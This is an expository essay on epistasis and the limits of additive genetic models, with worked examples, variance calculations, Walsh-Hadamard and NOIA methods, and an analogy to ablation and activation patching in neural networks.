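# Epistasis and Context-Dependent Gene Effects as Limits on Additive Explanation

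## Genes, traits and the idea that effects add up

Epistasis is an interaction between genes in which the effect of a change in one gene depends on which version of another gene the organism carries. The additive model, the most common way to explain a trait from genes, leaves out this dependence. It starts from a baseline and adds one fixed effect for each gene variant. Additive models predict many traits well, but in experiments that change genes singly and in pairs, the effect of a change often varies with the rest of the genome and with the environment.

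Some biologists respond to this conflict by arguing that additive accounts are good enough for most purposes. Others reply that an additive account can predict well yet omit interactions that an explanation should describe. A third view is that most interactions arise because effects add up on a hidden scale, which a single curve then converts into the measured trait. Researchers who study the inner workings of artificial neural networks face a similar difficulty, since the effect of removing or altering one part of a network depends on what the other parts are doing.

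### An invented plant

A locus is a position in the genome, and an allele is one of the variants found there. Most plants and animals carry two copies of each locus, one from each parent. An individual is a homozygote at a locus if its two alleles there are identical and a heterozygote if they differ. The alleles an individual carries are its genotype. A trait is any observable or measurable characteristic, such as height, and an individual's phenotype is its value for that trait.

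Imagine a plant whose height depends on two loci. One has the alleles A and a, the other B and b. A plant with neither A nor B grows to 50 cm, each A allele adds 5 cm and each B allele adds 3 cm. The nine possible genotypes then have these heights:

| Additive plant | bb | Bb | BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 50 | 53 | 56 |
| Aa | 55 | 58 | 61 |
| AA | 60 | 63 | 66 |

The additive model is useful because the B allele adds 3 cm whatever the genotype at the other locus. A breeder can measure this effect in any one row of the table, without knowing which row it is, and add it to the contribution of the rest of the genotype. The model needs only three numbers to describe the nine genotypes possible with two loci, and twenty-one to describe the roughly 3.5 billion possible with twenty.

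Now change the rule, so that each B allele adds 3 cm for every A allele the plant carries:

| Interacting plant | bb | Bb | BB |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Aa | 55 | 58 | 61 |
| AA | 60 | 66 | 72 |

Here a B allele adds nothing in an aa plant, 3 cm in an Aa plant and 6 cm in an AA plant. Each figure is correct for its genotype, but B has no single effect that holds across all three. A breeder who starts from aabb and changes one locus at a time will find that two A alleles add 10 cm and two B alleles add nothing. The breeder will then predict 60 cm for AABB, which is 12 cm too low. A breeder who works only with Aa plants will record 3 cm per B allele, as in the additive plant, and will see no sign that the effect of B depends on the A locus.

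Effects can also fail to add within a single locus. If Aa plants grew as tall as AA plants, one copy of A would have the same effect as two, and allele A would be dominant and allele a recessive. Geneticists use "dominance" more broadly for any case where the heterozygote differs from the midpoint between the two homozygotes. The effects of different loci can still add up when there is dominance. Cordell (2002), in *Epistasis*, writes the two-locus model without epistasis as the sum of a value for the genotype at each locus, and either set of values may include dominance. With dominance, this model is additive between loci but not in the number of alleles. The stricter additive model used for most prediction gives every copy of an allele the same effect.

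### One word with two meanings

The British geneticist William Bateson introduced the word "epistatic" for something narrower than a failure of effects to add up. Bateson (1907), in *Facts Limiting the Theory of Heredity*, an address to an international congress of zoologists, discussed the coat colours of mice. A gray mouse carries determiners for gray and for black. Without the determiner for gray the mouse is black, and without either it is chocolate. Breeders had described gray as dominant to black, but dominance properly relates two alleles of one locus, and these determiners belong to different loci. Bateson called the character that has to be "lifted off" before the lower one can appear "epistatic", and the character underneath "hypostatic". Cordell dates the word's first use to 1909 and Phillips (1998), in *The Language of Gene Interaction*, dates it to 1908, both slightly too late.

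Masking of this sort has a direction, since gray hides black but not the reverse. Many interactions have no such direction. In the sweet peas that Bateson and colleagues also studied, flowers are purple only if the plant has a dominant allele at each of two loci, and are otherwise white. If the dominant allele is missing at either locus, the allele at the other makes no visible difference. Cordell points out that nobody can say which locus masks the other in a symmetrical case like this, so calling it epistasis already stretches Bateson's definition.

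Phillips recounts that Bateson's Mendelians, who studied discrete differences such as coat colour, were at odds with the biometricians, who measured continuous traits such as height and calculated how closely relatives resembled one another. In *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher (1918) showed that the two bodies of work were compatible, because many Mendelian loci together could produce the smooth variation and family correlations that the biometricians had recorded. His calculations had to account for effects that do not add. The first was dominance. Going from aa to Aa and from Aa to AA each replaces one a allele with A, but the two replacements may change the trait by different amounts. A similar departure from additivity could occur between loci, and Fisher proposed the term "epistacy" for it.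 Two loci with two alleles each give nine genotypes, and Fisher saw no biological reason why the nine measurements should exactly match those obtained by adding one of three values for the first locus to one of three for the second.

Epistacy in this sense covers every departure from a sum, whether or not one gene masks another. The interacting plant is an example, as are the mice and the sweet peas once their colours are expressed as numbers. According to Cordell, Bateson's collaborator R. C. Punnett noticed that the two meanings differed when he reviewed Fisher's manuscript. The separate spelling might have kept them distinct, but it fell out of use in the 1950s, and "epistasis" came to cover both. Phillips found that Mendelian and molecular geneticists tended to keep Bateson's sense, while evolutionary and quantitative geneticists used the word for almost any interaction. The ambiguity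 caused little trouble for a long time, perhaps because the two groups seldom read each other's work.

### Variance and its parts

Fisher's paper also gave statistics the word "variance". The variance of a trait is the average squared deviation from its mean, and it has a convenient property: when independent causes each contribute to a trait, their variances add. An investigator can therefore ask what share of the variation in a population goes with each kind of cause. The usual partition is

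V_P = V_A + V_D + V_I + V_E

where V_P is the variance of the phenotype, V_A the additive genetic variance, V_D the dominance variance, V_I the variance from interaction between loci, and V_E the variance from the environment. This form assumes that genotypes and environments vary independently and that a genetic difference has the same effect in every environment. Where it does not, the partition needs a further term for gene–environment interaction.

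In a large population of the interacting plant, where mating is random and both alleles at each locus are equally common, a quarter of the plants are aa, half are Aa and a quarter are AA. The average effect of an extra B allele in this population is therefore 3 cm, and the same calculation gives 8 cm for an extra A allele. The best-fitting sum starts at 47 cm and adds 8 cm for each A and 3 cm for each B. It gives exactly the right height for the five genotypes that are heterozygous at one or both loci, but is off by 3 cm for each of the four double homozygotes. Those four make up a quarter of the population, so these errors contribute 9 × ¼ = 2.25 to the variance. The fitted sum accounts for the other 36.5 of the total genetic variance of 38.75. Additive variance is thus 94 per cent of the genetic total, even though the B allele has no effect in one background and adds 6 cm in another.

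So "additive variance" is a misleading name if one takes it to mean the variance due to genes that act additively. It is the variance that a sum can account for, and part of what the sum picks up here comes from the interaction. Dominance behaves in the same way. Hivert, Wray and Visscher (2021), in *Gene action, genetic variation, and GWAS*, give the algebra for a single locus. Let the two homozygotes have the values −a and +a, the heterozygote the value d, and let p be the frequency of the allele that raises the trait. The average effect of swapping one allele for the other is

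α = a + (1 − 2p)d

and the two variances are V_A = 2p(1 − p)α² and V_D = (2p(1 − p)d)². With complete dominance (a = d = 4), the formulas make 95 per cent of the locus's variance additive when the dominant allele has a frequency of 0.1, and only 18 per cent when it has a frequency of 0.9. The alleles do exactly the same thing to the body in both populations.

The sweet peas are a harder test because neither dominant allele colours a flower without the other. Hivert and colleagues score purple as 4 and white as 0 and make all the alleles equally common. The total genetic variance is then 3.93. Additive variance still accounts for 2.25 of this, or 57 per cent, while dominance accounts for 1.12 and interaction for the remaining 0.56. In 1954, C. C. Cockerham and Oscar Kempthorne worked out how to divide the interaction variance further: into interaction between the additive parts of two loci,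 between the additive part of one and the dominance part of the other, and between the two dominance parts.

Fisher tried the method on human height and attributed 62 per cent of the variance to the additive part, 21 per cent to dominance and 17 per cent to the tendency of like to marry like. These figures are now of historical interest only. They leave nothing for the environment, and Fisher warned of considerable sampling error. They also leave nothing for epistacy, which Fisher could not estimate because interaction between just two loci introduces four unknowns, more than the family data of the time could determine. For most purposes, Fisher treated whatever the additive part left over as behaving "in much the same way as an arbitrary error".

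That attitude rested on a view of how populations work. Fenster, Chao and Galloway (1997) describe a gene's additive effect as its main effect across different genetic backgrounds. An allele's background is the rest of the genome in which it sits. Fisher believed that members of a species mate more or less at random, so that every allele eventually occurs in every background and its average effect is what matters in the long run. The American geneticist Sewall Wright thought populations were much more divided, with alleles often confined to a few backgrounds. If Wright was right, an average over the whole species describes circumstances in which few alleles ever occur.

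A partition of variance also cannot measure the effect of anything that does not vary. In the extreme case described in *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding*, the most genetically diverse lines in a population all have the same phenotype, so the genetic variance is zero, no matter how active the cells of each line are in producing that phenotype. If every plant has the same working copy of a gene, that gene explains none of the variance in height, even if no plant could grow without it. Fisher had made a related point when he asked readers to avoid loose talk of a "percentage of causation", because it blurs the difference between an individual and a population.

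### Parts of a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output by putting lists of numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers that a part of the network produces for a given input are its activations. A component is any part that an investigator treats as a unit, such as a neuron, a whole layer, or an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction in the space they span, that goes with some recognisable property of the input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the components share a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each component takes the current total as its input and adds its output to it, so the stream is a running sum with one term for the input and one for every component so far. This sum only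 partly resembles the additive plant. Each component's output is a nonlinear function of the total it receives, so removing an early term can change the later ones.

Investigators find out what a network component does by interfering with it. In ablation, they remove its contribution, or replace it with an average over many inputs, and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, such as two sentences that differ in one name, copy a component's activation from the first run into the second, and check how far the output moves towards the answer for the first sentence. In steering, they add a chosen direction, called a steering vector, to the activations while the network is running to shift its behaviour, for instance towards a more formal style.

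A geneticist who knocks out a gene in one laboratory strain and a researcher who ablates an attention head on one set of prompts both measure the difference between two outcomes with everything else held fixed. In the additive plant, that difference is the same for every genotype. In the interacting plant, an effect of 3 cm for a B allele is correct for Aa plants, correct as an average for a population with one particular mix of alleles, and wrong for aa plants. The investigator can't tell from the measurement alone which kind of plant it came from. Both fields have to find out when an effect measured in one context holds in another.

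## Two measures of epistasis: functional and statistical

The smallest experiment that can reveal epistasis compares four genotypes: the starting type, two types with one change each, and a type with both changes. Geneticists measure epistasis in two ways. Functional epistasis concerns what a change does in particular genotypes. Statistical epistasis concerns how much of a population's variation does not fit a sum of single-locus effects, so it depends on how common the alleles are as well as on what they do.

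### Four genotypes

Consider haploid organisms, such as bacteria, which carry one copy of each locus and so have no dominance. Write 0 for the allele found in a chosen reference genotype and 1 for the alternative. Then y10 is the trait value of an organism with the alternative allele at the first locus only, and y00, y01 and y11 follow the same pattern. The first change has the effect y10 − y00 when the second locus carries its reference allele, and y11 − y01 when it carries the alternative. Hansen (2013) defines functional epistasis as the dependence of such effects on the genetic background. For two loci, its size is the difference between the two effects:

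e = (y11 − y01) − (y10 − y00) = y11 − y10 − y01 + y00

If the effects add, e is zero. Swapping the two loci leaves the expression unchanged, so e is a property of the pair. The formula isn't specific to genes. A researcher can record a neural network's output with neither, either, or both of two components patched, and put the four outputs into the same formula.

In the invented cases below, the first change alone adds 2 and the second alone adds 4. Only the value with both changes differs between cases.

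| Case | y00 | y10 | y01 | y11 | First change, with the second present | Second change, with the first present | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No epistasis | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | +2 | +4 | 0 |
| Magnitude | 10 | 12 | 14 | 19 | +5 | +7 | +3 |
| Masking | 10 | 12 | 14 | 14 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Sign | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| Reciprocal sign | 10 | 12 | 14 | 9 | −5 | −3 | −7 |

In magnitude epistasis, each change alters the size of the other's effect but not its direction. In masking, the first change makes no difference once the second is present, as with black under gray in Bateson's mice. In sign epistasis, a change that raises the trait in one background lowers it in another, and in reciprocal sign epistasis this is true of both changes. The value of e alone does not identify the case. An e of −2 means masking here because the first change adds exactly 2 on its own. If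 it added 5, the same e would reduce its effect to 3.

The formula assumes that independent changes add, and Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, warn that an investigator must justify this assumption before calculating anything. Suppose one mutation doubles a trait and another triples it, in any genetic background. The four values are then 1, 2, 3 and 6, so e is 2, but it is zero on a logarithmic scale. Because antibiotic resistance tends to increase multiplicatively, *Evolution of high-level resistance during low-level antibiotic exposure* took logarithms before calculating the epistasis among five resistance mutations.

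Geneticists have also called functional epistasis "physiological", "biological" and "compositional" (Álvarez-Castro, 2012, *Current Applications of Models of Genetic Effects with Interactions Across the Genome*). Some would reserve the word "functional" for physical interactions between molecules. The formula does not describe how molecules interact, and e can differ from zero for two genes whose products never come into contact.

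### Average effects in a population

Outside the laboratory, there is seldom an obvious reference genotype. The human genome has roughly 10 million sites with two common variants, and *Uncovering the Genetic Architectures of Quantitative Traits* calculates that these sites alone allow three to the power of ten million possible genotypes. Nobody could measure an allele's effect in every one. Fisher's solution was the average effect, which *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* describes as the slope of a linear regression of the trait on the number of copies of the allele.

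Suppose, for example, that a haploid bacterium can digest a certain sugar only if it has both of two alleles, each of which supplies one necessary enzyme. The trait equals 1 if it can digest the sugar and 0 if it can't. Then y00, y10 and y01 are all 0, y11 is 1, and e is 1. Let p1 and p2 be the frequencies of the two alleles, and assume linkage equilibrium, meaning that the alleles occur together as often as they would by chance.

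Let x1 and x2 be the number of copies, 0 or 1, that a bacterium has of each allele. The regression finds the sum c + α1x1 + α2x2 with the smallest average squared error over the population. Because x1 and x2 are independent, α1 is simply the mean trait value of bacteria with the first allele minus the mean of those without it. Bacteria with the first allele have the trait if they also have the second, so their mean is p2. Those without it never have the trait. Hence α1 = p2, and by the same reasoning α2 = p1. For any trait that depends on two haploid loci,

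α1 = (1 − p2)(y10 − y00) + p2(y11 − y01) = (y10 − y00) + p2e

The average effect is thus a blend of the effects in the two backgrounds, weighted by how common each background is. The variance of x1 is p1(1 − p1), which gives the additive variance:

V_A = p1(1 − p1)α1² + p2(1 − p2)α2²

For each individual, the fitted sum misses the trait value by e(x1 − p1)(x2 − p2). The variance of these errors is the interaction variance, the usual measure of statistical epistasis:

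V_I = p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)e²

If both alleles in the example have the same frequency p, the additive share of the genetic variance comes to 2p/(1 + p).

| Frequency of both alleles | Average effect of each | V_A | V_I | Additive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1250 | 0.0625 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1458 | 0.0081 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0081 | 18% |

The bacteria work the same way in all three populations, and e is 1 throughout. The interaction variance is also the same at frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, but the additive variance is 81 times larger at 0.9 than at 0.1.

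The result depends on which genotypes are common. At a frequency of 0.9, 81 per cent of the bacteria have both alleles, 18 per cent have one and only 1 per cent have neither. Most of the contrast is therefore between bacteria with both alleles and those missing one, which lack the trait entirely. The fitted sum gives 0.99 for bacteria with both alleles and 0.09 for those with one. It is badly wrong, at −0.81, only for the rare bacteria with neither. At a frequency of 0.1, it fits the 81 per cent with neither allele almost perfectly but gives 0.19 instead of 1 for the few with both.

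The formulas for complete dominance at one locus gave the same 95 and 18 per cent, because the two copies of a recessive allele correspond to the two loci here, with that allele's frequency in place of p.

Reciprocal sign epistasis can cancel or even reverse an allele's average effect as the frequency of the other allele changes. If a trait equals 1 when exactly one of the two alleles is present and 0 otherwise, each allele adds 1 on its own and e is −2. The average effect of the first allele is then 1 − 2p2, where p2 is the frequency of the second allele. This effect is +0.8 when p2 is 0.1, zero when p2 is 0.5 and −0.8 when p2 is 0.9. Álvarez-Castro notes that a search that tests one locus at a time can miss such a gene because its effects in different backgrounds cancel.

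Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, argue that V_A usually makes up most of the genetic variance because of the order in which the terms are fitted. The regression first assigns as much variance as it can to single alleles, and V_I is what remains. A small V_I is therefore weak evidence that e is small.

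Average effects are still the right numbers for some questions. If both alleles in the digestion example rise in frequency from 0.5 to 0.6, the proportion of bacteria with the trait rises from 0.25 to 0.36. The two average effects of 0.5 predict an increase of 0.10, close to the true 0.11. But each average effect is now 0.6, so predictions that keep using 0.5 will become less accurate as the frequencies continue to rise. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* presents Fisher's theorem about natural selection in these terms, dividing the change in mean fitness into one part due to changing allele frequencies and another due to changing regression coefficients.

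### Three loci and more

With three loci, the epistasis between the first two may itself depend on the third. The third-order term is the value of e for the first two loci when the third change is present, minus its value when the third change is absent:

e123 = y111 − y110 − y101 − y011 + y100 + y010 + y001 − y000

The pattern of signs is that of inclusion–exclusion, a standard rule for counting overlapping sets. For any set S of changes,

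e(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) y(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself, y(T) is the trait value with exactly the changes in T, and the bars denote the number of changes in a set. Going the other way is simpler still. The trait value with the changes in S is the plain sum of e(T) over all the subsets T, starting with the baseline and the single effects.

Poelwijk and colleagues point out that higher-order interactions can exist without pairwise epistasis. For example, a trait may require three alleles at once. Starting from a genotype with none of them, adding any one or two has no effect, so all the single and pairwise terms are zero, yet adding all three produces the trait. An investigator who tested every pair but not all three together would conclude that the genes do not affect the trait.

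Each term corresponds to a set of loci, and each locus is either in the set or out of it, so n loci give 2^n terms. Three loci give eight: one baseline, three single effects, three pairs and one triple. There are also eight genotypes, so the full set of terms is no shorter than a list of the trait values, and each added locus doubles its length. *Experimental exploration of a ribozyme neutral network* considers the complete set of 65,536 combinations of sixteen mutations in a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that works as an enzyme. A typical protein domain has about 150 positions, and allowing a single alternative at each would give more than 10^45 combinations.

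Proteins can have any of twenty amino acids at a position, and *An extension of the Walsh-Hadamard transform to calculate and model epistasis* (Faure, Lehner and colleagues, 2024) extends the mathematics to more than two alleles per site. Diploids have two copies of each locus, so two alleles give three genotypes per locus, and the total number of genotypes grows as a power of three with the number of loci.

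A complete description of twenty loci has 1,048,576 terms, while a model that leaves out interactions above pairs has 211 and an additive model has 21. Whether the omitted terms are small enough to ignore depends on the organism and cannot be determined from these counts.

### One reference genotype or every background

All the terms so far start from one reference genotype. Biochemists usually work this way because they want to know what a mutation does to the ordinary, or wild-type, protein. The alternative is to average each effect over every possible genetic background.

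In an earlier version of their paper, Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2015) compared the two methods on the protein domain PDZ3 and the short peptide it binds. Of the three mutations, G330T and H372A are in the domain and T-2F is in the peptide. Each name gives the original amino acid, its position and its replacement. They converted earlier measurements of binding strength for all eight combinations to free energies, the scale on which independent mutations should add. A positive effect means weaker binding.

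| Other mutations present | Effect of H372A (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|
| None | +2.05 |
| G330T | +1.34 |
| T-2F | −1.71 |
| G330T and T-2F | −0.75 |
| Mean of the four | +0.23 |

H372A substantially weakens binding when measured from the wild type, but has almost no effect when averaged over the four backgrounds. The pairwise epistasis between H372A and T-2F also varies. It is −3.76 from the wild type, about −2.09 when G330T is present, and −2.92 on average.

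The averaged terms of every order come out of a single calculation, the Walsh–Hadamard transform. For two loci it amounts to four lines:

- mean = (y00 + y10 + y01 + y11) / 4
- first effect = (−y00 + y10 − y01 + y11) / 2
- second effect = (−y00 − y10 + y01 + y11) / 2
- interaction = y00 − y10 − y01 + y11

Every line uses all four measurements, and only the signs differ. These sign patterns are the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows are uncorrelated, though all the signs in a line may be reversed. The matrix for one more locus is four copies of the previous one, with the signs reversed in the bottom-right copy. Poelwijk and colleagues show that the reference-based terms come from the same transform, restricted to the measurements that involve the reference background.

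Applied to the bacteria that need two alleles to digest a sugar, the methods give these results:

| Term | Starting with neither allele | Starting with both alleles | Averaged over backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline or mean | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Change at the first locus | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Change at the second locus | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each change in the middle column is the loss of an allele. A microbiologist who knocks out either allele in a strain with both will find it indispensable, but adding either one alone to a strain with neither will have no effect. Each column is still enough to reconstruct all four trait values.

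Poelwijk and colleagues prefer averages for describing a system in general. They argue that H372A should not count as a general determinant of binding because its effect depends on the amino acid in the peptide, and the small average reflects this. In 2015 they called background averaging "the most informative" definition for this purpose, but in the 2016 version they wrote only that it "may be". The caution seems right, because 0.23 is not the effect of H372A in any of the four backgrounds, and a mutation whose effect is always small could have the same average. Equal weighting also counts genotypes that hardly exist as much as common ones. The researchers themselves say that most combinations of mutations across a whole protein domain would probably be nonfunctional, and that averages over them would not be meaningful. Biologists now disagree about how much such reference-free averages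 reveal about proteins, a dispute closely related to the choice of scale.

Averaged terms do have a clear practical advantage in that they don't change when an investigator drops the higher orders. If a regression on the PDZ3 data starts from the wild type and omits the three-way term, its estimate for H372A falls from 2.05 to 1.63, because the remaining terms absorb what the missing one explained. The average stays at 0.23. Greene (2023), in *A Primer for the Walsh transform*, nevertheless suggests that an ordinary regression can give researchers much of the information in the Walsh coefficients.

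### Converting one description into the other

The formula for the average effect already connects the two approaches. With three loci it becomes

α1 = e1 + p2e12 + p3e13 + p2p3e123

where e1 is the effect of the first change in the reference genotype. If the other changes have a frequency of zero, only e1 is left. If they have a frequency of one half, every background counts equally and α1 is the Walsh–Hadamard average. For H372A this gives 2.05 − 0.35 − 1.88 + 0.42 = 0.24, which matches the 0.23 in the table apart from rounding. With the frequencies of a real population, α1 is Fisher's average effect.

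*Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* generalises this to a family of descriptions, one for each probability distribution over the possible sequences. A uniform distribution gives the averaged terms, and a distribution with all its probability on the wild type gives the reference-based terms.

José Álvarez-Castro and Örjan Carlborg had built a model for such conversions in 2007. They called it NOIA, for "natural and orthogonal interactions". "Natural" refers to the effects of actual substitutions in one genotype. "Orthogonal" refers to population effects that are statistically independent of one another, so that removing one leaves the rest unchanged. Le Rouzic and Álvarez-Castro (2008), in *Estimation of Genetic Effects and Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, write it as

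G = S · E

Here G lists the trait values of the genotypes, E lists the genetic effects, and S is a matrix that depends on the chosen reference, which may be a single genotype or the mean of a population. For one haploid locus, the equation gives a trait value of μ − pα for an organism without the allele and μ + (1 − p)α for one with it, where μ is the population mean. The matrix for several loci is the Kronecker product of the single-locus matrices.

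The conversion relies on the fact that G does not depend on allele frequencies. An investigator estimates the effects in one population, multiplies by S to recover the trait values, and then multiplies by the inverse of the matrix for the new reference:

E_new = S_new⁻¹ · S_old · E_old

In the digestion example with frequencies of 0.5, the mean is 0.25, the two average effects are 0.5 and the interaction is 1. These numbers return the trait values 0, 0, 0 and 1. Applied to those trait values, the matrix for frequencies of 0.9 gives a mean of 0.81, average effects of 0.9 and an interaction of 1. The matrix for the genotype with neither allele gives a reference value of 0, two effects of 0 and an interaction of 1. The functional and statistical descriptions contain the same information if an investigator keeps every term. If the investigator keeps only the additive terms, the information lost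 depends on the reference. According to *Genes, environments, and traits*, the older models of genetic effects were developed mainly for prediction and were poorly suited to explanation, which NOIA helps to provide.

Álvarez-Castro, Le Rouzic and Carlborg (2008), in *How To Perform Meaningful Estimates of Genetic Effects*, applied the conversion to about 800 chickens from a cross between Red junglefowl, the wild type, and White Leghorns, a domestic breed. They examined two interacting loci that affect growth. The Leghorn allele at one locus had an average effect of +4.47 grams in the crossbred population. Its additive effect was −10.33 grams when recalculated from the junglefowl genotype. That estimate has a standard deviation of 6.24, so the change of sign is less certain than it appears from the two figures alone.

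The same data show how misleading a sum of single effects can be. The additive effects alone predict that a bird with only Leghorn alleles at both loci would gain about 19 grams less than one with only junglefowl alleles there. The interaction between these effects adds about 42 grams, so the model predicts that the Leghorn-allele bird would gain about 23 grams more.

Álvarez-Castro and colleagues also found that the choice of statistical model mattered even in this fairly large sample. The textbook model for such a cross assumes that the three genotypes at each locus occur in proportions of one quarter, one half and one quarter. Chance departures from these proportions made some of its estimates of genetic effects differ from NOIA's by as much as 53 per cent, and some variance components by 138 per cent. NOIA adjusts for the actual proportions at each locus, but it still assumes linkage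 equilibrium between loci.

No conversion can supply information that the sample lacks. Four diploid loci have 81 genotypes, and Álvarez-Castro calculates that in a cross of 800 animals each of the complete homozygotes would appear only about three times on average. Some would probably be missing, so estimates of the highest-order terms would rest on very few animals or none.

One way to manage with less data is to assume that interactions follow a simple rule. In Thomas Hansen and Günter Wagner's multilinear model, the epistasis between two changes is proportional to the product of their separate effects. For two diploid loci, this cuts the number of terms from nine to six. Le Rouzic (2014), in *Estimating directional epistasis*, uses the model to measure whether interactions tend to raise or lower a trait. The rule can fail, however, and whether it does may depend on the reference. In the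 digestion example, if the reference is bacteria with neither allele, both separate effects are zero, so their product is zero and the model wrongly predicts that bacteria with both alleles can't digest the sugar. If the reference is bacteria with both alleles, each loss has an effect of −1, and the model fits all four genotypes exactly.

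## The case that additive accounts are good enough

Most biologists who defend additive models accept that genes interact. They argue that a sum of the genes' average effects still accounts for nearly all the genetic variation in traits within a population, so it is good enough for predicting traits and responses to selection.

Fisher was content to treat interaction much like random error. Almost a century later, the American geneticist James Crow defended a similar attitude in *On epistasis* (2010). He contrasted two groups of researchers. Developmental biologists study individual genes, usually ones with large effects, and find plenty of dominance and epistasis. Breeders work with traits that depend on many genes of small effect, and have traditionally regarded epistasis as a nuisance. Crow thought the breeders were right for their own purposes, and that adding epistatic terms to their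 formulas was "likely to do more harm than good".

Part of Crow's case is that small effects are more nearly additive than large ones, for the same reason that the first term of a Taylor series is often a good approximation. Suppose a trait is a smooth function f of some underlying quantity, such as the activity of an enzyme, and two alleles change that quantity by small amounts s and t. Their separate effects on the trait are roughly f′s and f′t, where f′ is the slope of the curve. Their interaction is roughly f″st, where f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. If both changes become ten times smaller, so do the separate effects, but the interaction becomes a hundred times smaller. However, a trait with many loci has far more pairs of loci than single loci, so many tiny interactions could still add up to a large effect.

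### Why interacting genes produce additive variance

Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008), in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, tried to explain why estimates of genetic variance in many species come out mostly additive even though knowledge of biochemical pathways implies that interactions are widespread. For many traits, the narrow-sense heritability (additive variance divided by phenotypic variance, V_A/V_P) is about one half, so dominance, all kinds of epistasis and the environment together account for the other half. For bristle number in fruit flies, additive variance makes up about 80 per cent of the genetic variance.

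Their explanation begins with allele frequencies. A new mutation starts as a single copy, and most mutations disappear or stay rare, while a few spread to nearly every member of the population. Without selection, theory predicts a U-shaped distribution for the frequency p of the allele that raises a trait, with a density proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)]. At most variable loci, then, one allele is rare and the other is nearly fixed. Almost every individual has the same genotype at such a locus, so the average effect of an allele elsewhere in the genome will be close to its effect alongside that genotype.

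Hill and colleagues illustrate this with a model that looks hostile to additive explanation:

| Additive × additive model | cc | Cc | CC |
|---|---|---|---|
| bb | 2a | a | 0 |
| Bb | a | a | a |
| BB | 0 | a | 2a |

Each C allele adds *a* in BB individuals, subtracts *a* in bb individuals and has no effect in Bb individuals. If B has frequency *p* and mating is random, the average effect of C is *a*[*p*² − (1 − *p*)²], or *a*(2*p* − 1). When *p* is 0.1, 81 per cent of individuals are bb and only 1 per cent are BB, so the average effect is −0.8*a*, close to the effect of −*a* in bb individuals. When *p* is 0.5, BB and bb are equally common, so their effects cancel and the average is zero.

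| Frequency of B and of C | Average effect of each | V_A (in units of a²) | V_I (in units of a²) | Additive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8a | 0.230 | 0.032 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | −0.6a | 0.230 | 0.102 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | −0.4a | 0.134 | 0.176 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | −0.2a | 0.038 | 0.230 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |

A real trait would depend on many pairs of loci with different allele frequencies. The expected additive share for this model is 0.92 if the frequencies follow the U-shaped distribution in a population of 1,000, and still two thirds if all frequencies are equally likely.

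However, an additive model can fit poorly even when alleles are rare. For the bacteria that need two alleles to digest a sugar, the additive share was 95 per cent when both alleles had a frequency of 0.9 but 18 per cent at 0.1. An essay on human genetics, *Beneath the surface of the sum*, gives a similar result for a trait equal to the product of the allele counts at two loci. An additive model captures 80 per cent of the genetic variance at a frequency of 0.5 and 17 per cent at 0.05.

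Hill and colleagues reply that when allele frequencies make the additive share small, they usually make the total genetic variance small too. The genetic variance of the bacteria is about 15 times larger at a frequency of 0.9 than at 0.1. If a trait depended on equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the additive share would be 90 per cent overall, because the pairs that an additive model fits poorly would contribute so little variance. Hill and colleagues assume that alleles which raise the trait are as likely to be common as rare, but selection can upset that balance by keeping harmful alleles rare. When they simulated the history of individual mutations, the additive share fell to 44 per cent for harmful recessive ones, the lowest of the cases they tried, though these mutations also contributed the least variance.

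### Many loci, and an exception

The additive share depends on the form of the interaction as well as on frequencies. Hill and colleagues calculated it for several models:

| Model | All frequencies 0.5 | All frequencies equally likely | U-shaped, population of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dominance at one locus | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Additive × additive, two loci | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
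| Complementary, two loci | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Duplicate factors, two loci | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Duplicate factors, 100 loci | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Bateson's sweet peas follow the complementary model, since a purple flower needs a dominant allele at both loci. In the duplicate-factor model, a dominant allele at any one locus is enough, so only individuals that are homozygous recessive at every locus lack the trait. With L loci and all allele frequencies at 0.5, the additive share of genetic variance is 2L/(4^L − 1), which is 4/15 for two loci and about 20 in a million for ten. The share falls because losing a working allele at one locus hardly ever matters when another locus nearly always has one.

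The bottom row of the table shows that interacting genes need not produce mostly additive variance. Hill and colleagues argue that the model in that row is a poor model of real traits. Siblings would barely resemble one another, since the rare phenotype requires a combination of genotypes that siblings seldom share. The trait also would not respond steadily to artificial selection, whereas real traits do. With ten loci at allele frequencies of 0.5, only about one individual in a million would lack the trait, so there would be almost no variation to explain.

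Adding loci can also reduce the share of genetic variance that comes from interaction. Mäki-Tanila and Hill, in *Contribution of gene-gene interaction to genetic variation and its utilisation by selection*, point out that with more loci, more interactions contribute to each average effect, so additive variance can grow faster than interaction variance. Suppose every allele frequency is 0.5, each allele adds an amount *a* to the trait by itself, and each pair of alleles at different loci adds a further *a*. Interaction variance is then about 6 per cent of the genetic total with two loci and 2 per cent with ten. If each pair instead subtracts *a*, the average effects with two loci are zero and all the genetic variance is interaction variance, but with ten loci the interaction share is only about 3 per cent.

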